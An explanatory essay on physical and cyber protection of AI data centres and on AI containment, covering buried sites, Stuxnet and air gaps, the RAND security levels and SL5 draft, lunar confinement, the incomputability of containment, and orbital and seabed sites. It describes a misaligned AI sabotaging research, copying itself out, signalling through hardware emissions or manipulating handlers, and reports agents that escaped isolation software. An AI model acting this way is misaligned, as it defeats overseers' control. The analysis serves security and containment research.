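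Rock can therefore protect the chips well while leaving the things they need exposed. A buried AI site would still have water pipes, air shafts for its staff, entrances wide enough for equipment, and power lines unless it made its own electricity. An attacker can break those connections and force the chips to shut down, although most of the chips would probably survive. The operator would lose much less than if a missile hit an ordinary building and destroyed a whole data hall. But the AI would be down until the repairs were finished, so the attack would still succeed if the operator's aim was to keep it running during a war.

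The June 2025 attacks on Natanz damaged the halls and destroyed the site's main electricity supply and backup generators. Five months later, Albright and colleagues saw no sign of repairs to the electrical equipment. Iran had scattered at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably so that another raid would not destroy them all. The researchers also took this as evidence that the plant wasn't operating, because a running plant would need the chillers.

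### Can the surface works be protected?

An operator could try to make these connections smaller, build spares, and defend them. Each measure helps somewhat, and Iran has tried versions of several.

Small surface works are realistic only for a small site. A 10-megawatt bunker, where an operator might run a finished model for its most important users, could send its heat out through a pipe about 33 centimetres wide. If the outlet were damaged, the bunker could store a day's heat in a reservoir inside the mountain holding about 20,000 cubic metres of water, or eight Olympic swimming pools. A gigawatt site would need about 800 such pools to store a day's heat, and after that its chips would be idle until somebody repaired the outlets.

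Duplication works better at large scale. Suppose a gigawatt site needs ten cooling outlets, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and the operator builds fifteen, spaced well apart. The site loses no capacity until an attacker destroys a sixth outlet, and each hit from then on removes only a tenth. But an attacker could break pipes, pumps and cooling towers with ordinary missiles instead of a GBU-57, or with drones, as the damage in the Gulf suggests. Destroying six outlets would cost a state far less than building six would cost the operator. All fifteen would also need underground connections to the chips, and every opening in the rock is another place where a blast could enter.

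Designers can at least make tunnel entrances harder to hit. Outside a tunnel at Isfahan, Iran seems to have built two thick barriers that stop a missile from flying straight in. At Pickaxe Mountain, a newer underground complex near Natanz, the tunnel entrances have U-shaped bends. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* says a bend could weaken the shock wave from an explosion and stop a missile from flying down the tunnel. Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* reports that CSIS thinks even a GBU-57 could have difficulty destroying the complex completely. This design may fix Fordow's worst weakness, but nobody has tested it in an attack, and a bend in the tunnel doesn't protect a chiller outside.

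Air defence could protect the chiller. The day after the Fordow strike, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Two American Patriot batteries and Qatari crews defended it, after warnings that began that morning. Caine believed it was the largest Patriot engagement in American military history and said the crews had "crushed it", though he acknowledged reports that something had got through. An air base can keep operating after one hit, and a data centre with fifteen outlets probably could too, but one with a single cooling plant might shut down. Defence and duplication therefore work best together, though a long campaign could use up the interceptors and then destroy the spare outlets.

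Repairs can also limit the harm. In March 2026, a separate strike put three holes in the hardened roof of Taleghan 2, a suspected nuclear weapons research site southeast of Tehran. By early July, Iranian workers were apparently laying steel mesh to seal the holes with reinforced concrete, according to The Indian Express' *Is Iran rebuilding it's nuclear facilities razed by US?*. An operator with spare pumps and transformers stored underground might restore cooling much sooner, if its crews could work outside without being attacked again. Israel bombed the roads to Fordow the day after the American raid to delay crews from returning to the site.

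Burial works best for things that don't have to run while they are under attack. L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* reports that American and Israeli strikes blocked the tunnels of Iran's underground missile bases for several weeks, but crews reopened most of them with bulldozers and dump trucks. The missiles inside didn't need cooling water while the tunnels were blocked, and stored spare chips or a drive holding a model's weights wouldn't either.

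## Does cutting the network keep attackers out, or the AI in?

Rock doesn't stop an attacker who comes in through a data cable, so an operator may want to remove the cable too, leaving an air gap around the AI. The gap could keep attackers out (protection) or keep the AI in (containment). Air gaps have been used for longer for protection, and that history includes another attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

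### The worm at Natanz

Iran guarded the Natanz plant and kept its control systems off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm probably still reached them in 2009. It took over industrial controllers, changed the speed of the motors they ran, and hid the change from the operators.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that Stuxnet would have needed a removable drive to cross the air gap. They suggested that it first infected personal computers connected to the internet, and that Natanz staff then unknowingly carried it into the plant, perhaps months later. The plant needed staff to run, and they apparently had some reason to bring files in.

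Being offline didn't keep the plant's workings secret either. The code contained almost the exact normal running speed of Iran's centrifuges. If Natanz was the target, the attackers also knew which controllers the plant used, which Iran had never let international inspectors see in detail.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed there at the peak. Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary. Iran's centrifuges already broke at rates of up to ten per cent a year. A badly made batch could also explain the losses, although not why those machines had run for so long before failing. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that a software attack had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges. By October 2011, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2011) treated it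 as established that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000.

How much time Iran lost to Stuxnet is still disputed. O'Reilly's *Strategic Cyber Effects* cites General Michael Hayden's high estimate of two to three years. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the attack might even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, her reasons were that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

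The output figures support the lower estimates. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused a temporary slow-down at best. Production rose even while the centrifuges were failing. But nobody knows how fast it would have risen without the attack, and the lost machines may have been hard to replace. According to a follow-up by Albright's institute, quoted in the Iran Times, Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. The institute concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

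The air gap failed to keep the worm out, though it probably made the attack harder. Without a live connection to the controllers, the attackers had to decide in advance what the worm would do. An isolated AI site would offer attackers similar openings. Its pumps and chillers would also run on industrial controllers, and its operator would sometimes want to bring in new software, data and replacement parts.

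### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives AI developers a common scale for judging how well they protect their models. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including password theft, bribery and military takeover, then asked what it would take to stop increasingly capable attackers. Each level of the scale includes all the measures from the levels below it.

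| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who aren't aiming at anyone in particular | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can use the weights and how, two independent layers of security |
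| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made attacking it a priority. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and no attack has tested them. RAND also lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, including Google, Microsoft, several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme.

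RAND's researchers considered only the theft of weights, which matters when the scale is applied to sabotage. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running. Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, for example, even to fix a critical fault. That rule is sensible against a thief, but it could help a saboteur who wants the AI offline by making any breakdown last longer.

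### What the highest level asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. Its members include security engineers from leading AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. Unlike RAND's researchers, Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect AI systems against corruption and disruption as well as theft.

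The design places smaller isolated areas inside a larger one. The outer area is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers work and AI systems run experiments. It can span buildings in different cities, joined by encrypted lines. The inner areas, called weight enclaves, hold the computers that work directly with the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may directly connect two of them.

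A weight enclave still has to send out results, so the designers put a hardware limit on how fast any data can leave. The limit works because weights are so much larger than most of what people want from a model. RAND puts the largest models in the terabytes. If an operator caps the line at one megabit a second, a hacker who got in would need about three months to send out one terabyte, by which time somebody should have noticed. The same line could carry about 40 pages of text every second.

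Bigger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage drives, so the plan normally involves removable drives, which probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Encryption protects the data if a drive is stolen on the way, but it doesn't remove a fault that was already in the files when an authorised person copied them.

The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, generally without windows. Visitors pass through a small chamber whose two doors never open at the same time. Wireless devices are banned, and metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronics give off, which a skilled spy can use to recover information. Openings for power or ventilation must not compromise the shell's security, which would be hard to achieve at a site with cooling pipes several metres wide.

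Thiergart and colleagues assume that walls can't stop insiders. They sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and no one may act alone in carrying out a critical operation on the weights. The company rechecks its most trusted staff every 13 months. But a company can't search government records the way an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attacker they have in mind. They leave open whether governments would have to take part.

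The main difficulty with suppliers is time, because the operator should ask chip makers for better security features while they are still designing the chip, years before delivery. The operator should also inspect parts and test a sample of chips before accepting them, since an attacker who alters a chip in the factory could bypass every other protection. Where an encrypted line leaves a building, the traffic must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

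All incoming data likewise waits in a physically separate area while software scans it for hidden attacks, and people review whatever it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best existing detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Sixteen years after Stuxnet, this is still the weak point of an air gap, because the operator can control who brings something in and hold it for inspection but can't be sure it is harmless.

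### What isolation costs, and who has it

A weight enclave would make researchers' daily work harder. They couldn't write a few lines of code inside it and run them right away, because all code would first need to be tested and cryptographically signed. Quick experiments would have to run in the outer network, without direct access to the weights.

Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible, because the sites have to exchange far more data than the capped lines would allow. The draft's most specific suggestion, which its authors call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on drives once a day. An operator who wanted this much security would therefore probably have to put its training chips in one place, where they would be more vulnerable to bombing than if they were spread out.

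RAND's experts disagreed about these drawbacks too. Some believed an operator could limit outgoing data with little harm to legitimate work, while others said the limits would cause severe harm and wouldn't be effective. They also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

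The biggest drawback of isolation is that outside customers lose access to the model. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect a very advanced model to be most valuable for automating the laboratory's own AI research. A company that relies on selling access would have to keep a weaker model online for customers, or put a second copy of the strong one on a connected system, where it would be easier to steal. RAND exempted models in public use from complete isolation and said protecting them at SL5 would need further research.

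Isolation also protects a model's weights better than the methods used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips and data could use stolen methods to train its own model without access to the isolated weights.

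In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described the task force's goal as giving American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The draft of March 2026 sets a target of 2028 or 2029 and covers only the preparations that have to start years ahead. According to the draft, existing AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and makers of commercial chips don't count physical tampering among the attacks they defend against. This suggests that no laboratory had reached SL5 when the draft appeared. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to building what it describes.

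### A machine on the Moon

The same isolation might also keep an AI in. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of weights equally well whether a spy or the model itself is sending them out. They want shielding partly because an advanced AI might learn to signal through the radio noise of its own hardware. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically for a misaligned AI, though they expect later versions to include some.

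A more drastic proposal, made by the blogger alby13 (2025) in *Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence*, is to keep a superintelligence on the Moon, powered by its own small nuclear reactor. People would talk to it over a monitored link, watch it with satellites, rovers and drones, and stop it from using lunar soil or ice to build anything. They would rehearse with weaker systems first and keep a way to switch the machine off. The source is a personal blog post written with the help of AI, and it contains no detailed design. It is useful mainly as an extreme example of containment by distance.

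Distance would help contain the AI. An AI on the Moon couldn't easily send a machine back to Earth without people seeing it coming. It would also have no technician nearby whom it could persuade to connect a cable or walk out with a storage drive. But the rovers and drones watching it would be the nearest machines that could move, and it might find a way to take control of them.

The link is a much bigger problem, as it was for the proposed vessel in space. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and a radio signal covers that in 1.3 seconds, so an answer would take only a little over two and a half seconds longer to arrive than one from a computer in the next room. It could still contain a clever lie or a program with a hidden flaw.

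alby13 acknowledges that the AI could manipulate its handlers or hide harmful information in its messages, and at one point recommends one-way communication. If messages could only travel to the Moon, nobody on Earth would get an answer. If they could only travel to Earth, nobody could ask a question, yet people would still be reading whatever the AI chose to send.

An AI is useful only if somebody eventually acts on its output. If it designs a drug, a factory makes the drug and patients take it. If it recommends an economic policy, a minister may adopt it. In both cases the AI affects the world through people, who often ask for its help because they couldn't have worked out the answer themselves. An AI whose output nobody used would be much safer, but there would be no reason to build it.

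An operator can restrict what the AI is allowed to output. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested letting a confined AI answer only yes or no, which would leave it little room for persuasion. It would still have some influence, because twenty such answers are enough to pick one option out of a million. The operator could also ask only for things that people can check without trusting the AI, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line. Both restrictions work equally well wherever the AI is housed, but they exclude much of what people would want from a superintelligence.

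The evidence that an AI could talk its way out is thin. The best-known experiment is a role-play from 2002, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer decided whether to release it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites it as a sign that even a machine that only answers questions could manipulate people. A few private conversations between humans can't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but they do show that text alone can change some people's minds.

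In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past software meant to isolate them and reached computer systems outside the company. The incident is evidence only about software barriers. The agents' computers had a physical route to the outside, and programs decided what could use it. A machine with no cable or radio has no such route to misuse. The incident is more relevant to the lunar proposal than to a sealed vault, because the proposal's monitored link also depends on something that decides what may pass.

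### Can a monitor be perfect?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no monitor could decide this perfectly. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no predictor can always be right.

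Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Call the AI's program R, and call the information it receives about the world D. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always tells correctly whether running R on D would harm people. A guard could use it to block every harmful run and allow all the others.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Run on its own, with no connection to the world, T can't hurt anybody.
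3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two parts. It runs T on I, and if T ever finishes, it does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, the program never gets to its second part and nobody is hurt.
5. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops, and if it is "harmless", T runs for ever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

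Suppose, for example, that T searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have studied since 1742, is that no such number exists. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture. Other choices of T would pose any number of equally hard problems.

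Finally, Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence. They assume that such a machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. A guard would then face the general problem, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. It doesn't show that a particular machine in a vault will get out, or even that nobody could predict what that machine will do. Many programs are easy to predict, which is consistent with Turing's theorem. A program that only prints one word, for example, will obviously stop. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point, and note that people use billions of programs every day without formal proof that they are safe.

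The theorem is also about prediction, not physical barriers. Step 2 of the proof assumes that a program cut off from the world does no harm. An operator who removed every connection and never read the output wouldn't need to predict anything. The difficulty returns when people want to use the output, because someone then has to judge whether acting on it is safe.

Even then, a guard can block every harmful program by refusing whatever he can't prove safe. He will also refuse some harmless programs, but the impossibility proof only rules out a checker that blocks all harmful programs and allows all harmless ones. Engineers already work this way with some railway software, restricting what a program may do until they can prove that it behaves correctly.

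Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, which require a lot of information about the world and freedom to use it. They may well be right, but their argument is about what people will demand from the machine. An operator willing to ask less of it, and to discard many good answers along with the doubtful ones, could have more safety than the theorem seems to allow, even without putting the machine on the Moon.

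## Would orbit or the seabed put it beyond attack?

A few AI chips are already in orbit, and companies plan to launch far more. The companies mostly want sunlight and freedom from planning disputes, so nobody has designed these systems mainly to survive sabotage. These systems are still the most concrete evidence on whether being in orbit can protect an AI.

### A few chips and a million planned satellites

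In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that large data centres on the ground use by the thousand. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. Both appear in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost and feasibility study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

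The next steps are also small. Starcloud plans to launch a 450-kilogram satellite in January 2027 that would generate about 8 kilowatts, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers*. Its successor, Starcloud-3, would weigh three tonnes and supply 200 kilowatts, but it needs SpaceX's Starship rocket, which Starcloud's chief executive thinks may be ready for customers in mid to late 2028. Matching the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 on the ground would take about 4,700 satellites of that size. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put the company's AI chips on satellites that fly close together and exchange data by laser. Google hoped to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

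SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites' radio links, for permission to launch up to one million data centre satellites. About 17,000 satellites operate today. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), lasers would link the new satellites to one another and to SpaceX's existing Starlink network, which would pass their data to ground stations.

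The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned against it. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines, but the order requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, so the company must apply again before it goes higher. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* adds that the decision covers specific radio links for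 backup and control, and isn't a full permit for a million working data centres.

SpaceX is more cautious with investors than in public. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that the company expects to start deploying AI satellites as early as 2028. But it warned in its share prospectus that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). It also says in its *S-1/A* that AI satellites at scale make economic sense only if it can reuse every part of Starship. SpaceX has since caught a returning Starship at its launch pad, although the booster from the same flight exploded. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about as much as those on Earth if launches cost $100 a kilogram, compared with about $1,500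 in early 2026. It doubts that they will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is energy. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel gets nearly constant sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Satellites also avoid the growing local opposition to data centres. American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict them in the 2026 midterm elections. Forethought lists security as a secondary consideration and concludes that an orbital data centre would be harder to steal from but easier to destroy.

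### Who can still reach a satellite

A satellite 550 kilometres up is about as far from the ground as London is from Edinburgh. Nobody can break into it or drive a truck bomb up to it, and it has no access road to block. The drones that hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf can't fly anywhere near that high. There are no staff on board who could steal a drive. Designers could also leave out docking ports and removable storage, so that a visiting spacecraft would have no easy way to copy the model's weights.

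People handle the satellite before launch. An operator could limit the risk of theft by launching it without the weights and sending them up later over an encrypted link, but someone at the factory could still plant a fault in the hardware.

States with the right anti-satellite weapons, such as missiles, lasers or other spacecraft, can disable a satellite in orbit. The satellite is easy to find because its path is predictable, and in a near-polar orbit it passes over almost every country. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Buried Deep in SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that some foreign governments had publicly discussed using anti-satellite weapons against Starlink.

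Attackers with no space programme can still target the equipment on the ground. An antenna behind a fence is no harder to damage than an electricity pylon. Losing one antenna would do little to a network like Starmind, because the lasers could send its traffic to another station. Control centres matter more, since there are fewer of them and they can command every satellite. An operator needs to protect and duplicate them much as it would a data centre. The operator also depends on a handful of launch sites to replace satellites.

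### Ways to disable a satellite

Missiles are the best-tested weapon against satellites. On 15 November 2021, Russia fired one from the ground at Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, and broke it into about 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their docked capsules in case the debris hit. The United States, China and India have also shot down their own satellites. The tests show that missiles work against a single satellite on a known path, but nobody has tried to bring down hundreds in a short time.

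Another spacecraft can disable a satellite without breaking it up. In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it into a higher orbit, out of the way of working ones. China presented this as a way to deal with space debris, and it is useful for that, but a state could use the same technique to drag a working satellite out of position or turn its solar panels away from the Sun. A towing craft can handle only one target at a time and uses fuel to reach each one, so it would be a poor weapon against thousands of satellites in many different orbits.

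Lasers can interfere with a satellite from the ground. In October 1997, the US Army aimed lasers at an ageing American satellite, and a low-power beam meant for alignment temporarily blinded its sensor. Blinding might do much less harm to a data centre than to a spy satellite, because a data centre needs optical sensors for navigation and laser links but not to run its chips. High-powered microwaves would be more dangerous because they could damage the electronics. Forethought cites a US Defense Intelligence Agency judgement that China is actively pursuing such weapons. That judgement is weaker evidence than a test would be, and it doesn't establish how quickly such a weapon could move from one satellite to the next.

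A nuclear explosion in space could affect thousands of satellites at once. In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion left a belt of fast-moving electrons trapped around the Earth. Over the following months, the radiation disabled at least half a dozen satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first, at a time when very few were in orbit.

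Google has tested how much radiation its AI chips can take. The memory began to behave irregularly at a little under three times the dose Google expects a shielded chip to receive in five years, but the chip had no permanent failure up to twenty times that dose. These results suggest that the chips could withstand ordinary space radiation, but they don't show that a satellite would survive a nuclear attack, which could also wear out its solar panels. Such an attack would hit every country's satellites in the affected orbits, including the attacker's, and would probably provoke a forceful response.

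Jamming is much cheaper, because the attacker only has to drown out the radio signal. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely defeated it by updating the software so that the signal changed frequency. In 2026 Iran jammed several radio bands and sent false GPS signals, and more than 80 per cent of the data failed to arrive. SpaceX cut the loss to about 10 per cent in some areas but never fully restored the service.

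Jamming would keep people near the jammer from using the chips in orbit, but only until the jammer was switched off or destroyed. The chips would keep working, and customers elsewhere could still use them, especially if lasers carried the data to ground stations far from the fighting.

### The satellites survived and the service failed

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, hackers attacked Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet network. They broke into the network that Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The modems could no longer connect, even though the hackers had done nothing to the satellite.

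Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their internet connection. In Germany, the wind turbine manufacturer Enercon lost remote access to 5,800 turbines, which kept generating electricity. In May, the European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia. The satellite kept working throughout, but customers with dead modems could not use it, and Viasat had to send out nearly 30,000 replacements.

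An orbital AI service would have the same weakness. Damage to terminals, ground stations or the software that connects them could cut off its customers while all its satellites kept running normally. Viasat's engineers could at least ship new modems, but if hackers sent a similar command to the computers on a satellite, nobody could deliver a replacement part. The hackers might also disable the whole constellation at once if all its satellites ran the same software and accepted commands from the same control network.

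Engineers can reduce this danger by giving each satellite a small recovery program that remote commands can't alter, so that it can reject the damaged software and load a clean copy. They can also require two control centres to approve any change and update a few satellites at a time. A data centre on the ground could use most of these precautions too. Forethought calls the ground equipment and its connections the weak link. The Viasat attack supports that judgement, though its target was a communications network and nobody has yet built a large orbital data centre.

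### A castle on the biggest hill

Participants in an online discussion of Forethought's report disagreed sharply about how safe such a system would be. One called an orbital data centre "a castle on top of the biggest hill" and suspected that companies wanted them partly because the owner could do business with anyone on Earth and only a military strike could stop it.

Another participant replied that an orbital data centre would be much weaker than a castle, because its owner can't afford to reinforce it and can't easily repair it. Destroying it would also carry a lower human and political cost than bombing a building. No staff would die, no neighbourhood would burn, and the owner couldn't take hostages. The same participant conceded that mercenaries and lone attackers would have a harder time than on Earth. The argument was therefore mainly about states. (They also disagreed about how far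 ordinary law could control the owner.)

The reply is right about a single satellite, because armour heavy enough to stop a missile would cost far too much to launch. But the owner of a constellation can afford to lose some satellites if there are more of them than an enemy can shoot down. Forethought says an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs a few million to replace.

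AI satellites might cost more than that, since they would carry expensive chips. Forethought's middle estimate for one gigawatt of orbital computing is $35 billion over five years. The table shows that sum divided equally among the parts of two possible designs, assuming each strike costs $30 million and always hits.

| One gigawatt of computing | Number of parts | Value of each part | Strikes to destroy half | Cost of the strikes |
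|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate satellites of 200 kW, the size of Starcloud-3 | 5,000 | $7 million | 2,500 | $75 billion |
| Modules of 40 MW, joined in one large station | 25 | $1.4 billion | 13 at most | $390 million at most |

Against the separate satellites, the attacker would spend more than four times what the owner lost and would need 2,500 missiles, far more than any country has shown it can fire into space. The owner could launch replacements in batches. These numbers support the case for orbit as a defense, but they assume that the attacker uses a new missile each time. A reusable laser or microwave weapon that could disable satellites for less than $7 million each would give the attacker the advantage.

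The second design, a long-term proposal by Starcloud, would be very poorly protected against attack. Its modules would dock to a shared structure so that cables could carry data between them much faster than lasers can between distant satellites. One missile could destroy a module worth nearly fifty times as much as the missile, and might break up the rest of the station.

Google's design falls in between. Its satellites would be separate but very close together, because lasers carry much more data over short distances. Google has described a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, some only 100 to 200 metres apart. If a missile broke up one satellite and scattered 1,500 large fragments evenly in all directions, a neighbour 150 metres away that presented an area of 200 square metres would be hit by one fragment on average. Real debris doesn't spread evenly, and thousands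 of smaller pieces could also do damage, so one strike could plausibly cripple several satellites in the cluster.

Satellites are safest when spread widely around the Earth. That arrangement suits running trained models, because each satellite can handle requests on its own. Training needs constant traffic between chips, which pushes designers towards tight clusters and large stations that are easier to destroy.

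Debris also affects the attacker's decision. Two objects in low orbit can collide at about 10 kilometres a second, a speed at which a one-kilogram fragment has as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Fragments at 550 kilometres usually fall back to Earth within years, but at 1,000 kilometres, near the top of Starmind's planned range, they can stay up for centuries. If enough fragments hit other satellites and create more debris, they could start a chain reaction of collisions, called Kessler syndrome, that makes some orbits unusable.

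A country with many satellites has good reason to avoid scattering debris, since it can't choose whose satellites the fragments hit. A country with few satellites has much less to lose, and could threaten to scatter debris through an orbit where a rival has thousands. Forethought considers this a way for a reckless state to take out many data centres at once. One participant in the discussion suggested that a chain of collisions might suit an attacker who could pass it off as an accident. The cost of 2,500 missiles doesn't protect the data centres from someone willing to ruin the orbit for everybody, although nobody knows how much debris this would take or how quickly it would work.

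Satellites have so far coped well with the debris in orbit. Forethought reports no confirmed Starlink failure from a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years in orbit. Starlink satellites make more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions, or 35 to 40 each. At that rate, a million satellites would together make more than one every second, and the real rate could be higher because they would also have to avoid each other. A reader of the report pointed out that debris can damage a satellite without making it fail, and that a small fragment could puncture a data centre's coolant-filled radiator, which Starlink satellites apparently lack.

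Starmind would add to the problem even without an attack. Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham, warned that even a one per cent failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit every year, according to Head Topics' *SpaceX Starmind Approved*. As a rough check, if each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to maintain a million, and one per cent of those is 2,000. SpaceX plans to test new satellites at a low altitude before raising them, so that any that arrive broken fall back quickly, but this doesn't help with those that fail later.

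Although the satellites have no crews, debris from an attack could also endanger people on space stations, as the Russian test showed. The Lowy Institute warns that fragments could threaten weather, navigation and disaster-response satellites for years, even if their owners had no part in the conflict. A government might also mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a wider attack on its military satellites. Still, a leader who would hesitate to bomb a staffed building might be more willing to disable a few uncrewed satellites, especially with a weapon that makes no debris. A small attack meant as a warning may therefore be more likely in orbit than on the ground.

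The castle comparison is fair if the attacker is a gang, a mob or a lone bomber. Against a powerful state, the owner's protection comes mostly from having thousands of satellites and very little from their altitude.

### Under the sea

The seabed has one clear advantage over a mountain, which is that the surrounding cold water can carry away the computers' heat. But it is much easier to reach than it sounds. Microsoft's Project Natick experiment put servers in a sealed steel cylinder about 35 metres down off Orkney, within reach of a trained recreational diver. A protester or petty thief would still struggle to do much there, but the site would keep out fewer people than orbit would.

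Deeper water doesn't rule out an attack by a small group. In September 2022, explosions broke three of the four Nord Stream gas pipes, which lie 70 to 80 metres down in the Baltic Sea. German prosecutors allege that a handful of people, including divers, did it from a hired yacht. At greater depths an attacker needs more specialised equipment, but some states have it. In 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from nearly 5,000 metres, using a ship disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel. An operator that put its model's weights on the ocean floor would therefore have to consider theft by a navy as well as destruction.

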